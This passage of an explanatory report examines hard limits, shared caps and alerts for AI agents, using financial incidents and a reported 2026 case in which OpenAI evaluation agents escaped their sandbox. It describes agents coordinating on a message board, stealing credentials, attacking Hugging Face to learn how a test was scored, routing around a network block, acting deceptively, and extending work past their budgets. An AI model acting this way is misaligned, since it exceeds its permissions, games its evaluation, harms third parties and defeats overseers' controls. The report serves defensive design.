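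The agents reached the internet on 8 July. They targeted Hugging Face's systems to find out how the test was scored, which METR considers a more important motive than stealing the answers. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them. Early on 11 July the agents obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's own servers. The share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

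By 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Neither account says that an alert or a limit at OpenAI ended the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

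Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

### What OpenAI noticed and when it acted

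OpenAI describes three alerts and one earlier observation by its staff:

| Date | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the internal service, which agents had overloaded | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it had found |
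| 8 to 13 July | None reported | None reported |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

The people who received the alert of 27 June investigated it and correctly identified the source, including the message board, but let the run continue. An alert can therefore fail even when someone reads and understands it, if that person misjudges how serious it is.

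After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face more than three days later.

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent later found another way out. OpenAI does not say whether the block alerted anyone. Blocked attempts like this are useful warnings, though some have innocent causes. In May, for example, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent a task that required files from the internet.

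The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. The first attempt to stop the runs came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Agents kept working during that time, reading 956 stored secrets and taking control of a server. This interval is the delay *d* in the formula for harm under an alert.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

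### Budgets for each agent

Neither account mentions a numerical limit on the agents' outbound requests, per agent or in total, though OpenAI may have had one. The controls that OpenAI describes restricted where agents could connect. Blocking a destination amounts to a limit of zero requests to it, but the limit fails if an agent finds a route around the enforcement point.

Each agent had its own budget for its task, and some budgets were large enough for several days of work. According to METR, the agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer continued the research and coordinated hundreds of other agents. The project could therefore outlast any one agent's budget, much as a refund agent can get a new allowance by starting a new session.

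Agents with little budget left also agreed to risky experiments. Some sacrificed their own tasks to give the others information about the scoring system. A budget for each agent limits how long that agent works, but not how much the group learns or does.

### One limit for the whole group

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If each agent may make 10 outbound requests a minute, 700 agents can make 7,000 a minute without any of them exceeding its limit. A shared limit of 500 a minute counts every agent's requests together and refuses the 501st, whichever agent sends it. The organisation can also divide the 500 among the agents in advance:

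| Rule | Most requests a minute from 700 agents | From 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute for each agent | 7,000 | 200,000 |
| 500 a minute for the group | 500 | 500 |
| 500 a minute, divided equally | 500, or 0.7 each | 500, or one each every 40 minutes |

The actual attack suggests that a limit on each agent would have to be very low to make a difference. The 17,000 events Hugging Face recorded average about 24 for each of the 700 agents. Under a limit of 10 requests a minute, an agent could make 24 requests in less than three minutes. Recorded events are not the same as requests, and some agents did far more than others, but most agents might never have reached that limit.

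Their messages were just as sparse. According to METR, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on the main message board in its first three hours, not counting files, or about one message per agent every eight minutes.

A shared limit requires more coordination, because every gateway that forwards requests has to use the same counter. An ordinary server can easily handle 7,000 attempts a minute, or about 117 a second. But if the counter fails, the gateways must refuse every request to keep the limit hard, and all the agents' legitimate work stops until someone repairs the counter.

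If each of ten gateways had a fixed share of 50 requests a minute, they would not need a common counter, but this would have the same drawback as dividing a broker's limit among exchanges.

A shared limit also lets some agents use up the allowance that others need. Suppose 650 agents doing legitimate work make a total of 325 requests a minute, while 50 others attempt 10 a minute each. Together they attempt 825 requests a minute against a limit of 500. If the requests arrive evenly mixed, the gateway refuses about 39 per cent of them, including 128 legitimate requests a minute, which are false stops.

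Adding a limit of one request a minute for each agent solves this problem. The 50 agents can then make only 50 requests a minute together, which brings the total to 375. The shared limit caps the total, and the individual limit stops a few agents from taking most of it.

Even with both limits, legitimate agents may all need the network at once. If 700 agents start together and each has to download five software packages, they make 3,500 requests, which take seven minutes at 500 a minute. A queue like the virus throttle's would delay these downloads instead of refusing them. A halt that lasts until a person lifts it would interrupt all 700 agents, including those doing nothing wrong. That may be acceptable in a laboratory test, where it delays some results, but it would be more disruptive for agents serving customers.

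The organisation must also decide which agents belong to the group. OpenAI's agents worked in separate evaluation runs and used two different models, so a limit for each run or model would have given them several allowances. Counting at a shared network exit avoids this, because it works without identifying which agents are cooperating. However, it misses traffic that leaves by another route. OpenAI's agents also ran commands on computers outside the company, and requests from those computers would not have passed through OpenAI's exit.

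A shared limit also does not solve the problem seen in the PocketOS deletion, where a single request did the damage. In the Hugging Face attack, one request was enough to obtain secrets from Hugging Face's server, and the agents then shared them with the whole group.

### When agents make the same mistake

A 2026 paper on AI governance in finance argues that a ceiling on each action does not limit a firm's total exposure, and that agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at once. If 200 agents can each make one trade of up to $1 million and all of them misread the same news, they can take a $200 million position without any trade exceeding its ceiling. Citigroup's limit on each order likewise failed to cap the total size of its basket.

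When agents err together, the worst case is far larger than when their errors are independent, even if the average number of misbehaving agents is the same. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on a given day, and each misbehaving agent makes 10 requests a minute. If their errors are independent, about seven misbehave on an average day, making about 70 requests a minute in total, and more than 20 almost never misbehave on the same day. If all 700 always err together, none misbehaves on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day they make 7,000 requests a minute.

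The finance paper makes an argument but does not measure how often agents err together. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with that argument, since METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on one model. But the agents had other reasons to behave alike. They could read each other's messages, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the set that no model had solved. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because its "peers" were doing it. There was no comparison group of agents that ran on different models or could not communicate, so nobody can tell how much the shared model contributed.

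The same problem can affect a model that watches other agents. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. This mistake cannot happen with a counter, because a counter does not interpret the agents' reasons.

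### Blocking and watching after the attack

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. OpenAI also describes longer-term changes, some of which were still under way in late August:

| Measures that block | Measures that watch |
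|---|---|
| Outbound connections only to approved destinations | Detection of unusual traffic volumes, intrusions and data leaving the network |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a cached service where needed | Sensors on individual machines and decoys that reveal intruders |
| Separate firewalls, and controls to stop agents from changing their own network boundaries | Consistent monitoring of accounts and networks across research systems |
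| Virtual machines that isolate high-risk code, with two independent layers of network controls | Automated review of the models' written reasoning and actions |

OpenAI lists the check on traffic volume as a form of detection and does not mention a cap on the number of requests. Its blocking measures still work mainly by restricting where agents may connect.

When the automated review finds worrying activity, a connected system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff who received the 27 June alert would have been expected to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false.

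If each step takes the full 30 minutes, the agents have an hour to act. At the illustrative limit of 10 requests a minute for each agent, 700 agents could make 420,000 requests in that hour, compared with 30,000 under the shared limit of 500 a minute. An hour would still have been short enough in July, because the agents first stole secrets three days after they returned to the internet.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement in hindsight, and METR did not assess it. OpenAI also does not give the false alarm rate, which will affect how seriously staff take the pages.

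Staff who receive a page can end the experiment, and OpenAI is building tools to stop all evaluations of a given type at once. It is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short period. This would put a hard limit on how long agents can continue after a serious alert goes unanswered, but only if the monitoring raises an alert.

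## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the cases roughly by response time, from the start of the harm until somebody or something ended it. The response time was about five seconds for a worm behind a virus throttle, 45 minutes for Knight Capital's faulty program, and about two days for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. GitHub's and Amazon's limits come last because they are products, with no incident to measure.

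| Case | Counted unit | Scope | What blocked | What only warned | Response time | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus throttle (worm making 20 attempts a second) | New machines contacted | One computer | A slow release rate, then a halt | Nothing | 5.4 seconds | 5 connections escaped |
| PocketOS | Requests | One customer | Nothing | Nothing | None: the deletion took 9 seconds | No database for over 30 hours |
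| Citigroup | Dollars and shares | Each order | Limits on single orders, automatic suspensions | Pop-ups and 284 alerts | 14 minutes | $48 million lost, share prices moved in 13 countries |
| Knight Capital | Dollars of shares held | One account | Nothing | 97 emails and a screen | 45 minutes | Over $460 million lost |
| Hugging Face | Work budget; no count of requests reported | Each agent | Some connections; finally Hugging Face itself | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July | About two days | Commands run on 41 production workers, four private repositories copied |
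| Spending overruns | Steps, tokens or dollars | From one agent to an organisation | Often nothing | Notifications, or only the bill | Four days in one case | $235 in that case, about $2,150 in the largest |
| GitHub and Amazon | Changes, calls or dollars | One run or one session | The job that writes; the gateway | Logs | – | – |

Knight lost almost ten times as much as Citigroup. Knight's fault ran for about 3.2 times as long, its positions grew about 1.5 times as fast, and it lost about twice as much on each dollar of shares. Faster staff would have reduced both losses, but they could not have helped PocketOS, where the harm was complete before anyone could have read a message.

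### Four conditions

The throttle kept the harm from fast worms very small. It counted outgoing connections, which are how a worm spreads, and acted on each one before it left the computer. In the laboratory, the worm had no way to override it. When all 16 machines on the test network had a throttle, the limit applied to every machine that could spread the worm, and Nimda did not spread.

Four other cases each lacked mainly one of these conditions, so they give some idea of what each condition is worth.

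**The unit.** Railway's limit covered all of a customer's requests, and the agent could not lift it. But the limit counted requests, and a single request could delete a database, so the other three conditions did not protect PocketOS.

A limit can work as designed and still fail to prevent harm if its scope is too narrow. Nimda infected about half of a 16-machine network in 20 minutes even though 12 machines had working throttles, because it spread through the other four. Limits on individual agents leave a similar gap when agents share the work, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton expects attackers to deploy groups of agents that do this on purpose, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Such a group could keep each agent just below its own limit.

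A limit has to be applied in time to stop the action. Khan's first Python program had the right unit and scope, but it recorded each cost only after the call, so the sub-agents overspent their shared budget. Knight's $2 million limit could not stop any orders, because no component compared outgoing orders with it.

Citigroup's warning about the size of a whole basket had the right unit and scope, and it appeared before the selling began, but the trader could override it. The hard limit in New York was 40 times higher than the warning threshold and would have stopped the basket. The comparison between the warning and the limit is imperfect because the warning didn't show a figure that day, although the trader also confirmed a second box that showed the total.

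Most of these cases are on record because something went wrong, and companies have little reason to report limits that worked. The cases therefore show how harm gets past a limit, but not how often a limit that meets all four conditions is enough to prevent it.

### Choosing the number

To set a limit, a company starts from the agent's highest legitimate use, which it can usually find in its logs. The logs should cover at least a year to include annual jobs. The company also has to exclude past faults, because otherwise it could base the new limit on an old accident.

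An average is too low a starting point for a limit, and so is a figure that covers nearly every day. An agent that stays below its limit on 99.9 per cent of days has a false stop about once in three years, so a company with 200 such agents has one about every five days.

The next step is to add a margin for growth and unforeseen jobs. The margin can be larger when harmful use is further from normal use. In the throttle's trial, the queue never exceeded five requests in normal work, and the halt was set at 100, twenty times as many. This was safe because worms were so much faster than people. Citigroup has far less room. Its desk's genuine trades can be larger than a basket mistakenly entered with an extra zero, so a limit on size alone cannot block the mistake and still allow those trades.

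The last step is to multiply the proposed limit by the most that one unit can cost and compare the result with the loss the company can bear.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent change the prices of its 12,000 products. The agent made 400 changes on the busiest ordinary day last year and 3,000 on each of four sale days. The products cost the shop at most $5 each, and its website suspends a product after ten sales in a day until somebody checks it, so a price that is too low loses the shop at most $50. The shop can afford to lose $40,000.

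Starting from use, the shop takes 3,000 changes, adds a fifth and arrives at a limit of 3,600 a day. The worst case is then

3,600 × $50 = $180,000,

which is more than four times what it can bear. Starting from the loss instead, the limit is

$40,000 ÷ $50 = 800 changes a day.

That limit is twice the level reached on the busiest ordinary day, so it should cause few false stops for most of the year. But it would block most of the agent's work on the four sale days.

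One solution is to work in smaller batches of 750 price changes and restart the count only after a person has checked some of them. Without that check, four batches of 750 are the same 3,000 changes. A sample of 30 prices per batch is usually enough to catch a widespread fault. If a third of the batch is wrong, the chance that all 30 prices look right is about (2/3)³⁰, which is less than 1 in 100,000. If only 5 per cent of the batch is wrong, the sample misses the fault about 21 per cent of the time, but the loss from 38 wrong prices is at most $1,900.

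The shop could also let a named manager raise the limit to 3,600 for two hours on the morning of a sale. The conflict would remain, because the shop could still lose $180,000 in those two hours, but the larger risk would be confined to eight hours a year, when the manager knows about it and can watch the prices. The old limit has to return automatically. Otherwise the higher one may stay in place for years, as happened with Citigroup's limit on price moves. The agent must not have access to the manager's password.

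The third way is to make changes easier to reverse, so each mistake costs less. Suppose the shop holds every order for an hour before dispatch and can cancel it, with a $1 voucher as an apology. Ten cancelled orders cost $10 per product, so even 3,600 wrong prices cost at most $36,000, which the shop can afford. But somebody has to notice the fault within the hour, so the shop now needs an alert as well as a limit.

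### The cost of a false stop

A hard limit costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the limit of 800 wrongly stops the shop's agent 20 times a year, and each stop costs $500 in staff time and missed sales, for a total of $10,000 a year. Suppose also that once in ten years a fault would continue until it reached whichever limit was in place. The lower limit would then cut the loss from $180,000 to $40,000, saving $140,000 per fault, or an average of $14,000 a year.

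On these figures, the lower limit saves slightly more than it costs, but it would lose money with 30 false stops a year. A shop that could not survive a $180,000 loss should keep it even then, for the same reason that people buy home insurance even though it costs more than the average loss.

False stops do the most damage during an emergency. If thieves have stolen the passwords of 5,000 customers, an agent should reset them as fast as it can. A limit of 1,000 changes an hour, meant to protect customers' records, would leave the last thousand accounts open to the thieves for four hours.

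Stopping a job halfway can also create a new fault. Knight's failure began with new code on seven servers and old code on the eighth. An agent installing that code under a limit of seven servers would have left the same mixture.

The enforcement point can avoid stopping some jobs partway by counting all of a job's actions against the limit before any take effect. Database transactions and GitHub's separate writing job both allow this. Counting in advance is harder when an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. In that case, the company can reserve part of the allowance for undoing unfinished work, provided it has tested that the agent can undo it.

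The third objection to hard limits is that people set them too high to matter. Whenever a limit stops an agent by mistake, the person who set it hears about it, probably the same day, from a colleague whose work has halted. Nobody complains about a limit that is too high, so most of the pressure is to raise limits.

The throttle's margin shows that a limit can be far above normal use without being too loose. The multiplication is a better test. If the shop left its limit at 3,600 all year, the agent would rarely or never reach it, but the shop would still be exposed to a loss it can't bear.

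These are good arguments against limits that are badly chosen or that nobody can raise in an emergency. They are weaker against hard limits in general, because without them a person usually responds too late to stop a fast agent.

### What alerts can do that limits cannot

If a fault made the shop's agent set 300 prices too low every day, the agent would stay well under the limit of 800 but could lose the shop $15,000 a day. No limit on the number of changes could prevent this without also blocking legitimate changes on a busy ordinary day, when the agent makes 400. A worm that contacts slightly less than one new machine a second escapes the throttle in the same way.

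An alert can catch such a fault because it can use a different count from the limit. The shop could alert staff when it sells more than ten items below cost in an hour. This would be a poor hard limit, since shops sometimes sell below cost on purpose and blocking those sales would annoy customers. A false alert only takes somebody a few minutes to check. The shop still can't have many alerts like this, because Axelsson's arithmetic applies to each one and staff would stop reading them.

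Alerts also show when a limit is set wrongly. If legitimate jobs reach 800 changes every week, the number is too low or the agent's work has changed. If the agent keeps trying after a refusal, somebody should find out why, because it may find another way out, as one of OpenAI's agents did in July.

An alert that fires when the count goes above a hard limit should have almost no false alarms, because the count can't go that high while the limit works. At Knight, this alert would have fired as soon as the 33 Account passed $2 million. If the account had ever passed that figure on an earlier day, Knight would also have learned from the alert that nothing enforced the limit. The alert needs its own counter, because a fault in a shared one could disable both the alert and the limit.

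The two controls work best with the alert some way below the limit. If a legitimate job runs at speed *v* and a person needs time *d* to respond, the alert should fire at

A = N − *v* × *d*.

Suppose the shop's agent normally makes 10 changes a minute and the manager needs 15 minutes to respond to an alert. With a limit of 800 changes, the alert should go off at 800 − 150 = 650. If the job is legitimate, the manager can raise the limit before the agent reaches it, which prevents a false stop. If the agent has gone wrong and is making 10 changes a second, it makes the last 150 changes in 15 seconds, and the limit stops it before the manager can respond.

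### Official guidance on AI agents

Two public bodies issued advice on AI agents in 2026 that covers some of these controls. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the final version of its 12 practices for financial firms on 15 October. The practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer's testers found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

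The June draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) comes closest to a numerical limit in its advice on payments. It suggests human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions "above a certain value", and lets the firm set that value. In the terms used here, this is an overridable limit on each transaction, and by itself it does not cap the total. But requiring two people addresses what went wrong at Citigroup, where the trader who made the mistake could also dismiss the warnings.

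Some of the draft's other controls amount to limits of zero. Firms can prohibit certain actions, and they can deny agents access to payment systems so that a person has to make each payment. The draft also recommends a "kill switch", which lets staff halt an agent or restrict its actions.

The draft is more specific about monitoring. Firms should record which tools and data an agent uses and look for signs that it is going beyond its task, such as queries to databases it doesn't need. They should also monitor the people who approve its actions. If an employee accepts every recommendation unchanged, the firm should investigate whether that person is checking them. In 2020, Citigroup's auditors found that nobody was doing this kind of monitoring for overrides in its order system.

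The final version puts more weight on human approval than the draft did. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The FSB calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. It dropped a line from the draft about treating agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that the final practices also include continuous monitoring in proportion to each use's importance and risk.

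The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim and says formal guidance will replace it.

According to a consultant's summary (Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*), the NCSC starts with how much freedom an agent needs. An agent can be limited to making suggestions, act with a person's approval at each step, or act alone. The more freedom it has, the stronger the controls around it should be. The NCSC also warns against relying on the safeguards inside the model, because they "can be bypassed".

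Most of the controls that Heaton describes restrict where an agent can go and what it can use. The NCSC ranks network access in four levels:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only approved destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the same closed environment.

The recommended default is to deny everything and then allow what the task requires. This covers data leaks, which a limit on changes would miss. An agent with read-only access can leak private data by putting it in the address of a web page it requests, and one request may be enough.

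The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity, so that staff can see what each agent did and switch off one without switching off the others. Separate identities make it possible to limit each agent, but they are not enough on their own to limit a group of agents.

The table compares what the two bodies ask for:

| Control | FSB, June draft | FSB, final practices | NCSC, interim advice |
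|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | A value above which payments need approval, with no figure given | Triggers for approval, based on risk; CNA reports no figure | Heaton mentions no cap on the number of actions |
| Monitoring | Yes, of the agents and of the people who approve their actions | Yes, in proportion to importance and risk | Yes, with logs and a named person in charge |
| Human approval | For high-risk actions and larger payments | When a trigger applies | Depends on how much freedom the agent has |

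Neither body prescribes a number, which makes sense because a single limit for a bank's payments and a small shop's prices would be too loose for the shop or unworkable for the bank. But a firm could follow most of this advice and still have no cap on what its agents can do in total. Requiring firms to calculate the worst case and compare it with a loss they could bear would address this without setting a universal figure.

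Firms would have to repeat the calculation when an agent changes. The FSB warns in its final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Suppose the shop limits its agent to 800 calls a day, and each call changes one price. If the shop then gives the agent a tool that imports a whole price list, one call can change all 12,000 prices. The limit is the same, but the worst case for one call has risen from $50 to $600,000.
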